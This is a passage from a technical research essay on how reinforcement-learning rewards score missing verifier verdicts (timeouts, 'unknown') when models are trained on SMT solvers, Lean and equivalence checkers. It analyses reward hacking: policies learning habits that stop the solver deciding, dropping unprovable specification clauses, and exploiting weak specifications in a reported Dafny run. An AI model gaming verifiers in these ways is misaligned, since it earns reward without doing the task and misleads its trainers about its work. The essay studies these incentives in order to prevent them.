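A judge that is still unsure after an inspection should therefore always guess, since the penalty is only 0.3 for a wrong guess but 1.0 for staying uncertain. When verdicts were used as rewards for an agent, the trained judge left 0.4% of cases unresolved, compared with 1.9% for an untrained judge in the same system. It also agreed with the task's own evaluator more often, at 81.4% against 77.8%. The trained judge had first learned from another model's successful examples, so these improvements can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

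This works because the judge chooses whether to commit to a verdict. A policy that writes programs doesn't make that choice, since it only submits a program, and the solver succeeds or fails. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. When they use the finished judge to train an agent, the agent earns 1 if the judge reports success and 0 otherwise, so an uncertain verdict earns the same 0 as a failure. Their category of unresolved or invalid results also includes cases in which the evaluator returned no data, which the judge did not cause. The equivalent in program verification would be to penalize the policy when Z3 crashes or runs out of memory because of other jobs on the machine.

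Penalizing a model for giving up is easier to justify when giving up is always a mistake. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements and checked its answers with short Python programs. One version of their reward gives partial credit and subtracts 0.30 if the model answers "NONE" and 1.00 if its output can't be parsed. Every training statement is false, so "NONE" is always wrong, whereas a program the solver can't decide may be correct.

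The other version drops the partial credit and the penalty for giving up, which means saying that no counterexample exists. Both versions taught the model to find counterexamples about equally well, with average success rates of 0.49 and 0.46 over four training runs each. But when Zouak and colleagues showed the models 347 true theorems, the one trained with partial credit and the penalty recognized 34% of them as true, while the one trained without them recognized 65%. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit, but the penalty could also explain it, since the two rewards differ in both respects and the scores alone can't separate the effects.

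Of two systems that use Lean, one scores a timeout higher than a failure and the other scores it lower. Lean is a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written as a series of commands, called tactics. It is not an SMT solver, but some tactics, such as `nlinarith` for nonlinear inequalities, run their own searches and can take a long time.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) lists a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout, 0.1 for malformed output and 0.5 for output that fails a filter. If a timed-out proof otherwise earns the same reward as an invalid one, the penalty means it earns slightly less. If the run also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, as GRPO normally does, a penalty of 0.02 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 when all the other answers in the group are plain rejections.

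Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, reward each tactic as well as the whole proof. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error earns −0.05, and each one from the error onward earns −0.10. They describe a timeout as a failure but give it 0 for both the outcome and the tactics, slightly more than a failed proof earns. The difference matters most when no proof in the group succeeds, because the outcome part of the advantage is then zero for every proof. The tactic part, which they do not divide by a standard deviation, is −0.05 or −0.10 at the first token of each tactic in a failed proof and 0 in a timed-out one. In such a group, training therefore discourages failed proofs but not timed-out ones. This gives the policy a weak incentive to time out, but the average proof length stayed stable during training and gives no sign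 that the policy exploited it.

### Two experiments on time limits

When timeouts score at or near 0, the time limit determines how many correct answers count as failures. Both Lean projects varied this limit.

Kim and Yun tested time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each. It wrote Lean proofs of at most 1,024 tokens, without any reasoning in English. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and too few attempts earned a reward. The other limits did much better, and 15 seconds was the best overall. In some comparisons, both 10 and 15 seconds beat 30 seconds.

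Kim and Yun hypothesize that a short time limit filters out needlessly complex proofs, which steers the policy toward concise, standard ones that work better on new theorems. A longer limit could therefore hurt, even though it lets more correct proofs earn a reward.

Milikic and colleagues compared proof-checking limits of 60 and 13 seconds when training a prover with 8 billion parameters. They trained it for one pass over about 21,800 problems, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step and 64 Lean processes checking the proofs. They chose 13 seconds to match the checking time of a third setup, in which a trained model predicted the verdicts of slow checks. The final test used 488 competition-style problems from the miniF2F benchmark and gave Lean 180 seconds to check each proof. In the table, pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share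 solved by at least one of 32 attempts.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | about 1,050 s |
| 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | about 720 s |

With the shorter limit, pass@1 was 2.6 percentage points lower, or about 13 problems, and pass@32 was 1.6 points lower. Repeated tests of the same finished model varied by about 0.6 points in pass@1, so the 2.6-point gap is too large to come from test variation alone. The pass@32 gap is less certain, since that score varied by about one point between tests. More importantly, Milikic and colleagues trained only one model with each limit, and two training runs can differ by chance. They trained the setup with predicted verdicts twice, and pass@1 was 62.2% and 62.7%. This suggests that chance differences between runs are smaller than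 2.6 points, but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

The comparison also holds the number of training steps fixed, which favours the longer limit. A full run took about 50 hours with the 60-second limit and 34 hours with the 13-second one. In 50 hours, the faster setup could have completed about 250 steps instead of 170. It is unknown whether the extra steps would have closed the gap. For anyone with a fixed amount of computer time, that question is more relevant than the result at equal steps.

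Milikic and colleagues also measured how often attempts that time out are correct proofs. Of 24,576 attempts checked with a 60-second limit, 870 timed out. When they rechecked these with a 600-second limit, Lean accepted 463, rejected 334 and still reached no verdict on 73. Of the newly decided attempts, 58.1% were correct, close to the 63.9% among attempts decided within 60 seconds. Even if all 73 undecided attempts are wrong, 53% of the timeouts were correct proofs, so a reward that treats these timeouts as failures is wrong about most of them.

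Still, timeouts were rare enough to do little damage. Lean had accepted about 15,000 proofs within 60 seconds, so the 463 it missed are about 3% of all the correct proofs found. At that limit, the policy had little to gain by changing its style. A 13-second limit also fails every correct proof that needs between 13 and 60 seconds.

### Do short limits teach concise proofs?

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Fifteen seconds is a long time to check a bare proof of at most 1,024 tokens. Milikic and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 30,720 tokens, and their prover may have written proofs that take much longer to check. The machines and the versions of Lean also differed. The effect of a limit depends on how many correct proofs it cuts off, and a 13-second limit in one setup may cut off as many as a 5-second limit in the other.

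Besides concise proofs, chance could explain why results were better at 15 seconds than at 30, since Kim and Yun's repeated tests varied by up to a point for many of their models. Their scoring of tactics could also explain the difference. A failed proof that takes 20 seconds to check loses 0.05 or 0.10 per tactic under the 30-second limit and nothing under the 15-second limit, so changing the limit also changed how many failed proofs were penalized. Machine load may have affected the results too. Lean can count its own steps and stop at a limit, but the sample prompt that Kim and Yun print sets this limit to 0, which turns it off and leaves elapsed time as the cap.

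Milikic and colleagues' final test is a fairer test of whether a short limit teaches concise proofs, because its 180-second limit left time to check slow proofs. If training with the 13-second limit had taught a generally better way of writing proofs, that model should have done as well as the other one. It scored lower on both measures. A short limit may still make proofs more concise, but in this experiment any such benefit was smaller than the harm from losing the reward for slow, correct proofs. A direct test would train several models with each limit, then compare the length and checking time of their proofs on the same problems.

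The same reasoning applies to SMT solvers. Scoring no verdict as 0 favours answers that are correct and that the solver can decide, and a shorter time limit strengthens the preference for answers it decides quickly. The effects probably won't be the same size, because the two kinds of tool differ in several ways.

- *Length.* A Lean author spells out most of the proof, so a shorter proof often checks faster. In Dafny the solver does most of the search, and an extra assertion or lemma can save it a great deal of work. A short limit might then teach the policy to write longer answers with more hints.
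- *Extra time.* Raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds settled 92% of the Lean timeouts. For Z3, a longer limit barely changed the share of unstable queries in Zhou and colleagues' study. A search that has gone down an unhelpful path may not finish at ten times the limit either.
- *Correct answers among the timeouts.* The 58% found for Lean may be too high for Dafny, where wrong programs probably make up more of the undecided answers. No measured figure for SMT-based training appears in any of these studies.

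A team that trains with an SMT solver can measure what share of its timed-out answers are correct, as Milikic and colleagues did, by saving a few hundred of them and checking them again with a much longer time limit. If few are correct, scoring timeouts as 0 does little harm.

### What SMT-based systems do with timeouts

Most published systems that train on SMT verdicts treat a timeout like any other failed verification. Tan's two rewards do this, as do Ma and colleagues' environment and a system that trains on Dafny and Nagini, a Python verifier.

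Tan's staged reward gives 0.1 to a program that builds but does not verify, so it can reinforce timeouts in groups without a proof. If four answers in a group of eight don't build and the other four build but fail or time out, the latter four each get an advantage of +1. This is the same advantage a proof gets in a group where half the answers succeed. The effect is useful while the policy is still learning the syntax, and it weakens once nearly all its programs build.

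In *Re:Form*, Yan and colleagues give one reward for code that compiles and another for code that passes the Dafny verifier. They describe the second reward in terms of passing, so a timeout presumably earns only the first, as a failed proof would. Unlike in the usual task, the policy receives finished code and writes the specification for it. It can therefore easily avoid timeouts and unknown answers by leaving out whatever Dafny cannot prove.

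When Yan and colleagues used only these two rewards, a larger share of answers passed the verifier, but the specifications became weaker. The policy dropped clauses that Dafny could not verify and wrote trivial ones that passed. Some of the dropped clauses may have been false, and dropping those is an improvement. But a true clause that Dafny can't prove earns no more than a false one, so the reward creates the same incentive to drop both.

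To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a third reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. Dafny checks two implications for it:

- the reference preconditions imply the generated ones, so the new specification allows at least the same inputs;
- under the reference preconditions, the generated postconditions imply the reference ones, so the new specification promises at least as much.

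With this reward the specifications stopped getting weaker, but the pass rate was slightly lower. The solver also has to check the two implications, and those checks can also end without a verdict. If the code grants the reward only when Dafny proves both, a specification that is stronger but hard to compare with the reference gets no extra reward. The reward then favors specifications worded like the reference, because they are easier to compare.

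Another result from Yan and colleagues fits the idea that a reward for passing the verifier narrows what the policy writes. They looked for meaningful postconditions that appeared neither in the training data nor in the model's outputs before reinforcement learning. With 128 attempts per program, their main model wrote at least one for about 8% of the programs, while a variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%. The variant's pass rate was somewhat lower, but about the same share of its specifications matched or exceeded the reference. Because the variant was trained without any verification reward, the comparison doesn't show how much of the narrowing comes from missing verdicts.

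The table compares the rules across all these systems.

| System | Source of the verdict | Score for no verdict | Compared with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Dafny | 0, or 0.1 in the staged reward | same |
| Ma and colleagues | program verifier | reported as a failure to verify | same |
| Yan and colleagues | Dafny | reward for compiling only (inferred) | same |
| Milikic and colleagues | Lean | penalty of 0.02 | probably slightly lower |
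| Kim and Yun | Lean | 0 for the proof and for each tactic | slightly higher |
| Wang and colleagues, training the judge | the judge itself | −1.0 | lower |
| Wang and colleagues, training the agent | the trained judge | 0 | same |

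## No verdict scored as a pass

With u = 1, an answer earns the full reward unless the solver shows that it is wrong. The five proved or undecided answers in the example group then all earn 1, which gives a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each of the five has an advantage of +0.77, and each of the three rejected answers has −1.29. Training now makes answer 6, which is correct, more probable, but it reinforces answers 7 and 8, which are wrong, just as strongly. A proved answer also has less than half the advantage it had with u = 0.

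The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(\text{proved}) + P(\text{no verdict}) = 1 - P(\text{rejected})$$

If timeouts and "unknown" answers count as passes, a policy can reduce rejections by writing fewer wrong answers or by writing wrong answers that the solver can't decide. This rule is common in tools that search for counterexamples. Few designers would choose it deliberately for program verification, but a small mistake in reward code can have the same effect.

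### When "no counterexample" counts as success

A bug finder reports the errors it finds, and its users take an empty report as a good sign. Equivalence checkers, which compare two programs or two database queries, often work the same way. Researchers use them to score text-to-SQL systems by comparing the SQL query a model writes from an English question with a reference query. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), one family of checkers uses a solver to search all databases with at most n rows per table for one on which the two queries disagree. Finding one proves that the queries are not equivalent. If the solver finds none, the queries may still differ on larger databases, so "an exhausted search proves nothing, yet its verdicts are trusted".

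Suppose the limit is two rows per table, and the question asks which customers have placed at least three orders. The reference query groups orders by customer and keeps groups of three or more. The model's query wrongly keeps only groups of four or more. With at most two orders in the table, both queries always return nothing, so the checker finds them equivalent within the limit and would also pass a query that returns nothing on any database.

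Raising the limit slows the checker. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) compared limits for VeriEQL, one of these checkers. On one benchmark, a limit of one row found 45% fewer counterexamples than a limit of two. On another, a limit of three made the checker 13.6 times slower and found few additional counterexamples. The paper also follows a convention that calls a pair of queries "checked" if the tool found them equivalent within its limit or ended without finding a counterexample.

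Checks on hardware designs and compiled code can also be bounded. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for generated hardware designs, limits its proofs to 30 clock cycles, so it can miss bugs that appear only in longer runs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) also describes Alive2, which uses Z3 to check whether optimized code preserves the original's behaviour, as bounded. If such a tool returns only "equivalent", the result does not show whether it found a proof or reached its limit without finding a difference.

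Some tools distinguish a missing verdict from a pass. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) presents a checker for translated hardware designs with four verdicts (proved, mismatch, bounded and inconclusive). "Bounded" means that the proof attempt failed but a search over the first few cycles, eight by default, found no mismatch. The program then exits with an error code unless the user sets the option `--accept-bounded`. If a training harness reads only the exit code, this option presumably determines whether a bounded search earns 1 or 0. *NoTB* (2026), which groups hardware designs that behave identically, is stricter and joins two designs only if its tool has proved them equivalent.

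In principle, a search with a high enough limit can also prove equivalence. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* seeks a computable number B such that any two queries that differ will differ on some database with at most B rows per table. A search that reaches B without finding a counterexample then proves the queries equivalent.

### Passing answers by accident

Reward code can also pass undecided answers because its author didn't think of them. Here are two invented examples. The first tests only for a counterexample:

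```
result = solver.check()
return 0.0 if result == "sat" else 1.0
```

Its author knew that "sat" means a violation and treated every other reply as success. "Unknown" is one of those replies. The second example handles a timeout explicitly but gives it the wrong value:

```
try:
    return 1.0 if verify(answer) else 0.0
except VerifierTimeout:
    return 1.0   # not the model's fault
```

The comment shows a reasonable motive, since a busy machine can cause a timeout. But the line also rewards timeouts that the program itself causes.

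The solver rarely confirms a counterexample for Dafny's queries, so a check that rejects programs only on "sat" would fail almost at once. If the policy is correct 10% of the time and the solver confirms a counterexample for one wrong program in ten, the average reward before any training is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. A reward that high on hard tasks should make a designer suspicious. The exception handler is harder to notice because it affects only timeouts, and the reward looks normal as long as timeouts are rare.

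The closest published match to these examples is an algorithm in *SpotIt* (2025), which evaluates text-to-SQL systems rather than training them. The algorithm searches databases of increasing size and returns a counterexample if it finds one. It returns the same empty result whether it reaches its largest size without a counterexample, the solver times out, or the checker does not support the query. This suits a search for errors in existing scores, where each counterexample is valuable. If someone reused the algorithm as a reward and treated an empty result as a pass, every timeout would pass.

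A designer can catch both mistakes before training by running the reward code on a wrong program with a time limit too short for the solver to finish. If the program receives a reward of 1, the code scores undecided answers as passes.

### Rewards based on equivalence checkers

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to optimize code in LLVM's intermediate representation, the form in which the LLVM compiler rewrites programs. They used GRPO and had Alive2 compare each output with the original code. Their basic reward is

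$$r = t\,\bigl(1 + a(1 + m)\bigr) + b$$

Here t is 1 if the output has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 finds it equivalent to the original, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the result of LLVM's own optimizer. The term b measures textual similarity to that result, from 0 to 1. A well-formatted output earns 1 + b if Alive2 does not find it equivalent and 2 + b if it does, while an exact match earns 4.

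Fang and colleagues list "inconclusive" and "formally proven equivalent" as separate outcomes, so an inconclusive result presumably has a = 0 and earns the same reward as a wrong output of equal similarity. They also built their training set only from functions for which Alive2 had proved the LLVM optimizer's output equivalent to the input, so every training task has at least one good answer that Alive2 can verify.

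A policy can still be rewarded for equivalence when the verifier has done only a bounded search. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test cases in which Alive2 gave a wrong verdict, probably because it analyzes loops only to a limited depth. They consider this harmless for their purpose because the optimizations they target rarely restructure loops, but it would be a serious weakness for a policy that rewrites loops.

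At an intermediate stage, their reward may also give credit for timeouts indirectly. The model writes a first attempt, predicts Alive2's verdict on it and then gives a final answer. If the model and Alive2 both accept the attempt, the prediction earns 1. If both reject it, the prediction earns 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for matching Alive2's error message. The formula covers only these two verdicts, so an inconclusive attempt presumably counts as an error. A timeout message contains little about the code and may be easier to predict than a message about a specific mismatch, so the prediction for an inconclusive attempt could earn nearly 1. Fang and colleagues noticed the general problem that a wrong attempt with an accurate diagnosis can score as much as a correct one, but they report that in practice the policy moved toward writing correct first attempts.

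*Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write hardware assertions, which state how signals must behave over time, for example that an acknowledgement must follow every request within three clock cycles. The checker uses Z3 to search for a violation of the model's assertion while assuming that the reference assertion holds, then swaps the two. If neither search finds a violation within the chosen number of cycles, the verdict is "equivalent" and the answer gets the full weight of 1. An assertion weaker than the reference gets 0.6, and a stronger one gets 0.4.

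Zou and colleagues state that a pass within this horizon does not prove equivalence in general. Suppose the horizon is 20 cycles and the model's assertion wrongly requires the acknowledgement exactly 30 cycles after the request. The assertion can't fail within 20 cycles, so the first test passes. The second test finds a violation of the reference, so the checker reports the model's assertion as weaker than the reference and gives it 0.6, although neither assertion implies the other.

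The checker labels timeouts "unsupported", along with operators it cannot handle, such as one that requires an event to happen eventually. The main method, which trains the model to imitate a larger one, discards these answers. A separate comparison run used GRPO and gave an unsupported answer 0.15 if its syntax was valid, while an assertion that failed both tests earned 0. Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid treating unsupported operators like malformed text, but the rule also scores a timeout above a rejection, unlike the rewards of Tan, Ma and colleagues and presumably those of Fang and colleagues. In a group with seven rejected assertions and one unsupported one, the unsupported one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get with a reward of 1. The policy can also earn the 0.15 without slowing down the solver, by using a single unsupported operator.

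Text-to-SQL training can run another test before calling the solver. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) first runs the model's query on a real database and calls VeriEQL only if the result matches that of the reference query. VeriEQL then has 30 seconds and a limit of two rows per table. If a query passed without a verdict from VeriEQL, the reward would depend on the match alone. That is safer than passing a program that has met no other test, but how much safer depends on the database. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) describes an exploit, since fixed, in one public SQL reward and finds the same weakness in another reward that relies on a match on one database.

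### How steering would grow from chance timeouts

Even a policy with no tendency to avoid verdicts produces some undecided answers. Alive2 reached no conclusion on 1.5% of outputs from Fang and colleagues' untrained model. In Milikic and colleagues' Lean project, about 3.5% of attempts timed out at 60 seconds. *Veri-Sure* (2026) reports that one of the solver-based components in its hardware-design generator aborted in 4 of 30 runs because of a timeout, an unsupported construct or an "unknown" reply.

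If 3% of answers time out, about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one timeout. When the policy rarely solves the task, the solver usually rejects the other seven answers in such a group. With u = 1, the timed-out answer then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only proof in a group would get. The update raises the probability of every token in that answer, whatever caused the timeout.

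Most tokens in an undecided answer have nothing to do with the missing verdict. They occur just as often in rejected answers, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel across many groups. The effects of timeouts caused by a busy machine roughly cancel in the same way. But a habit that makes timeouts more likely appears more often in undecided answers than in rejected ones, so its probability rises a little with each update.

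The answers in a group must differ for this to happen. If a task is so hard to check that every answer times out, GRPO learns nothing from the group. The steering is stronger on tasks where some ways of writing an answer get a verdict and others don't. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of hardware benchmarks, ran an equivalence check with a 60-second limit on designs by several models. The check timed out four times, on designs from three models, and all four timeouts came from two tasks, three of them from a single multiplier task.

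For example, suppose that 5% of the policy's answers multiply two variables in a loop invariant. The policy is correct 10% of the time with or without this habit. The solver gives no verdict on 30% of the answers that have it and on 3% of the others, and these shares are the same for correct and wrong answers. With u = 1, the average rewards are

- with the habit: 1 − 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.37;
- without it: 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.13.

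A policy without the habit would have to raise its success rate from 10% to about 35% to gain as much by solving the task. That could take a long time on a hard task, whereas the policy already samples answers that show the habit.

A simple model shows how the habit would spread. Treat it as a single yes-or-no choice, let f be the share of answers that have it, and let Δ be the gap between the two average rewards. Leaving out the division by σ and the limits on each update, the expected push on the log-odds of the habit, ln(f/(1 − f)), is proportional to

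$$f(1-f)\,\Delta$$

The factor f(1 − f) rises from 0.0475 when f is 5% to 0.25 when f is 50%, so the push becomes about five times as strong. If Δ is constant, f takes nearly as long to go from 5% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. A short trial run could therefore end before anyone sees a change.

Once the habit is common, training also selects among its variants. An answer with two such products may end without a verdict 60% of the time, and the same process then reinforces it over an answer with one. If this continues until the solver decides almost nothing, nearly every answer earns 1 and the advantages vanish. No reward pushes the policy back toward answers the solver can decide. Judged by the reward curve alone, the policy would seem to have mastered the tasks, although the decided rate would have collapsed.

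These steps require only that some feature of the text makes verdicts less likely and recurs across samples. The policy doesn't need to know that a solver exists or represent a timeout as a goal. A model that understands solvers could find such features faster by trying constructions it knows to be difficult. The rule would reward it in the same way, so the reward record alone can't show whether a model intended to avoid verdicts or training merely selected for features that make them less likely.

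Whether the habit spreads also depends on how quickly the policy learns to solve the tasks. A correct answer earns 1 too, so on tasks the policy reliably solves, it gains nothing by steering the solver away from a verdict. The incentive is strongest on tasks the policy usually fails.

Under u = 1, training would favour undecided answers whether or not they were correct, so the share of correct ones could fall as training went on. This weakens an argument for passing them based on Milikic and colleagues' finding that more than half of the Lean timeouts they rechecked were correct proofs. If the same were true of an SMT solver, scoring undecided answers as passes would be right more often than scoring them as failures, but the policy in their study had nothing to gain from a timeout.

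### Tasks whose correct answer may be "Unknown"

In some logic tasks, the model reads a set of premises and decides whether a statement is True, False or Unknown. Unknown means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement. For example, if all engineers at a firm cycle to work and Mia cycles to work, the statement "Mia is an engineer" is Unknown, because people who aren't engineers may cycle too.

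A solver can confirm this with two queries. The first checks whether the premises can hold if Mia is an engineer, and the second checks whether they can hold if she is not. Here the solver returns "sat" both times, which proves that the premises leave the question open. If the first query returned "unsat", the statement would be False, and if the second did, it would be True. The label Unknown therefore requires definite answers to both queries. When the solver returns "unknown" or times out on a query, that result shows nothing about what the premises imply.

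A solver's "unknown" is easy to confuse with the label Unknown, both because they share a word and because the label is hard to confirm. To confirm it, the solver must return "sat" twice, which it often can't do when the premises contain quantifiers. Many of the items it fails to decide may therefore really be Unknown, so code that reads a timeout as Unknown could look accurate on a test set.

During training, the effect depends on who translates the premises into logic. If the policy does, it can write them in a form that the solver can't handle. Where the reward compares the result with a known label, such an encoding earns no more than answering "Unknown" outright. If the three labels are equally common, using these encodings on every item would earn one third of the maximum reward. A bonus for verified answers would make them earn more than an honest guess. If there is no known label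 and the policy is rewarded whenever the solver appears to confirm its answer, it can always earn the full reward by answering "Unknown" and writing hard encodings every time.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes formal checks between its reasoning steps. They class a timeout as a fatal error and penalize it more heavily than a badly formatted answer. This removes the incentive to write encodings that are too hard for the solver, but it also penalizes sound checks that happen to be slow.

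*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean instead of an SMT solver, distinguishes a failed proof from a justified "Unknown". For every question, the model writes separate arguments that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. The first two arguments can include a Lean proof. The third has no proof, and the reward compares its conclusion with both the known label and the model's final answer. Chen and colleagues state that two failed proofs do not certify "Unknown".

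The table shows how their scoring rules apply to the argument that the statement is true. The last three columns record whether the argument's conclusion fits the known label, whether Lean accepts a proof, and whether the conclusion agrees with both the proof result and the final answer.

| Known label | Final answer | Proof that the statement is true | Final answer score | Conclusion | Proof | Consistency |
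|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | True | failed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Unknown | failed, claim withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | Unknown | none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that answers "Unknown" because it can't prove a true statement earns only the point for consistency. It can't earn credit for a correct "Unknown" by making a proof fail, because that credit depends on the known label.

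Unknown labels rest on weaker evidence than True and False labels. Chen and colleagues kept True and False items only if Lean accepted a proof of the label, while Unknown items had to pass only a check of their formal translation. For datasets without an Unknown label, they used a stronger model to help separate Unknown items from False ones. Some items labelled Unknown may therefore have a proof that nobody found.

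With an 8-billion-parameter model, separate rewards for the three arguments raised average accuracy from 92.7% under ordinary GRPO to 93.7%. Training on random rewards also raised accuracy, from 90.0% to 91.9%, which means that little of the improvement can be clearly attributed to the content of the reward. These averages pool the three labels, so they don't show how well the model recognizes Unknown items.

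*Logic-Verified GRPO* separately reports accuracy on items labelled Unknown. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on two logic datasets, with Z3 checking each reasoning step and credit given in proportion to the steps that were valid. The model answered 55.6% of the Unknown items correctly, up from 41.7% before training. A version rewarded only for its final answer fell to 38.9%. The paper concludes that graded checks teach a model to distinguish a valid proof from the absence of any derivation.

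The percentages are consistent with 20, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 36. If there were 36 items, the gain is five items and the drop is one, and the difference between 55.6% and 41.7% has a standard error of about 12 points. A model can also score higher on Unknown items by answering "Unknown" more often, including on items that are True or False. Overall accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with both kinds of reward, so answering "Unknown" indiscriminately probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But if the reward counted Z3 timeouts as support for "Unknown", a higher score could also reflect reasoning steps that are hard for Z3 to check.

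### Is there evidence that steering happens?

No policy in the training runs described so far is reported to have learned to keep an SMT solver from reaching a verdict. This is little evidence of what would happen with u = 1, because the SMT-based systems with a published rule for timeouts don't give timeouts a reward of 1. Zou and colleagues' GRPO run comes closest, giving 0.15 for unsupported answers.

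Fang and colleagues' results offer a baseline for a reward that gives no credit for inconclusive outputs. On 4,386 test functions, the untrained model produced 64 inconclusive outputs, the model trained for correctness produced 72, and the final model, trained to write faster code, produced 66, so the share stayed near 1.5%.

This comparison understates the change, because 2,490 of the untrained model's outputs were copies of the input, which are easy to verify, and another 927 were not valid code. Assuming that no copy was inconclusive, Alive2 reached no conclusion on 6.6% of the remaining 969 outputs, which were valid and changed the code. For the model trained for correctness, the corresponding share was 1.7% of 4,166. Training that favours answers the checker can decide would produce such a drop, but a more capable model may also write cleaner code. Running the same training with a =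 1 for inconclusive outputs would directly test whether the reward steers the model towards decidable answers.

A loophole in a reward does not always affect the trained model, and its existence is not evidence that the policy exploited it. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* replaced the usual test on one database with a stricter one on databases the model never sees. It trained with three random seeds and changed only the reward. The stricter reward did not produce a better model on the kind of data used in training, and a gain of 1.6 points on another benchmark was within the variation between seeds. The policy may never have found the loophole, or the final scores may not reveal its use.

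The closest documented case of a policy exploiting an SMT-based reward is Tan's first Dafny run. Its average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Programs that built but didn't verify earned 0.1, so the share that verified could be lower than these figures. It was at most 2.2% at the start and between 53% and 58% at the peak.

Part of the rise came from specifications that were too weak or contained the answer. In the cowbell task, returning zero was enough. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the required number, and the policy called that function. Tan also saw the generated programs become shorter and then settle into nearly fixed templates.

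Tan examined only five logged prompts in detail, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from such tasks. A later filter for faithful, nontrivial specifications kept 196 of 677 tasks from the same source, which suggests weak tasks were common. On a filtered set that also included tasks from other sources, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Those tasks were harder and used a different output format, so the difference between the two peaks doesn't measure how much the policy had exploited weak tasks.

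The run resembles steering in that the policy sampled short programs that happened to earn the full reward, and training made them more common, which did not require the policy to understand why they worked. But the solver reached a verdict on these programs, and a timeout earned no more than a failed verification, so the reward did not favour timeouts.

The two shortcuts also differ in how easily a policy can find them. A weak postcondition is in the prompt, and a program that exploits it verifies nearly every time. A habit that causes timeouts is less reliable and may work in one group but fail in the next. Tan's run shows that a policy can find a reliable shortcut within 500 training steps, but not how long finding an unreliable one would take.

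## No verdict given a neutral score or left out of training

A neutral score gives an undecided answer a reward between those for a proof and a rejection. If a recheck shows that 40% of the answers that timed out are correct, a designer might set u = 0.4. But as when timeouts are scored as passes, that figure applies only to the policy that produced those answers, and training changes the policy.

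### The score at which steering pays

Suppose the policy can approach a task in two ways. If it works honestly, trying only to write a program that verifies, the solver proves a share p of its answers and reaches no verdict on a share q. If it steers, the shares are p′ and q′, with fewer proofs and more missing verdicts. The average rewards are p + uq for honest work and p′ + uq′ for steering, so steering pays when

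$$u > \frac{p - p'}{q' - q}$$

The numerator is the share of proofs that steering gives up, and the denominator is the share of missing verdicts it gains.

If p = 0.30, q = 0.10, p′ = 0.02 and q′ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.28/0.85, or about 0.33. With u = 0.2, honest work earns 0.32 and steering earns 0.21, so the reward favors honest work. On a harder task where p falls to 0.05 and the other shares stay the same, the threshold drops to 0.03/0.85, or about 0.035. With the same u = 0.2, honest work now earns only 0.07, while steering still earns 0.21 because its reward hardly depends on solving the task. A fixed neutral score therefore fails first on hard tasks, and a designer who tests it on tasks of average difficulty may miss the problem.

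The threshold also depends on the time limit. If a very short limit, such as the 5 seconds Kim and Yun tried in Lean, turned a third of the proofs on the easier task into timeouts, p and q would both be 0.20. The threshold would then fall from 0.33 to 0.24, assuming steering's own shares stayed the same.

The threshold depends on which answers lose their verdict. If a habit removes verdicts from correct and wrong answers alike, the threshold equals the policy's success rate on the task, so a low positive score can deter the habit. Multiplying variables, in the earlier example, is a habit of this kind, with a threshold of 0.10. If a habit removes verdicts only from answers the solver would have rejected, the policy loses no proofs and the threshold is zero, so even a low positive score can't deter the habit.

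Researchers who train models to say "I don't know" also have to choose a score for that answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to u = 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) points out that abstaining then gives a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being correct is below one half, however hard the training questions are. It replaces the fixed 0 with a reward that runs from −1 when all attempts succeed to +1 when all fail. This suits an honest "I don't know", which is most useful where the model would be wrong. Applied to missing solver verdicts, it would give the highest score on the hardest tasks, where the steering threshold is lowest. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes its fixed reward for abstaining as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. A fixed u could control the rate of missing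 verdicts in the same way, whether or not the designer intends it.

### A test of the threshold without a solver

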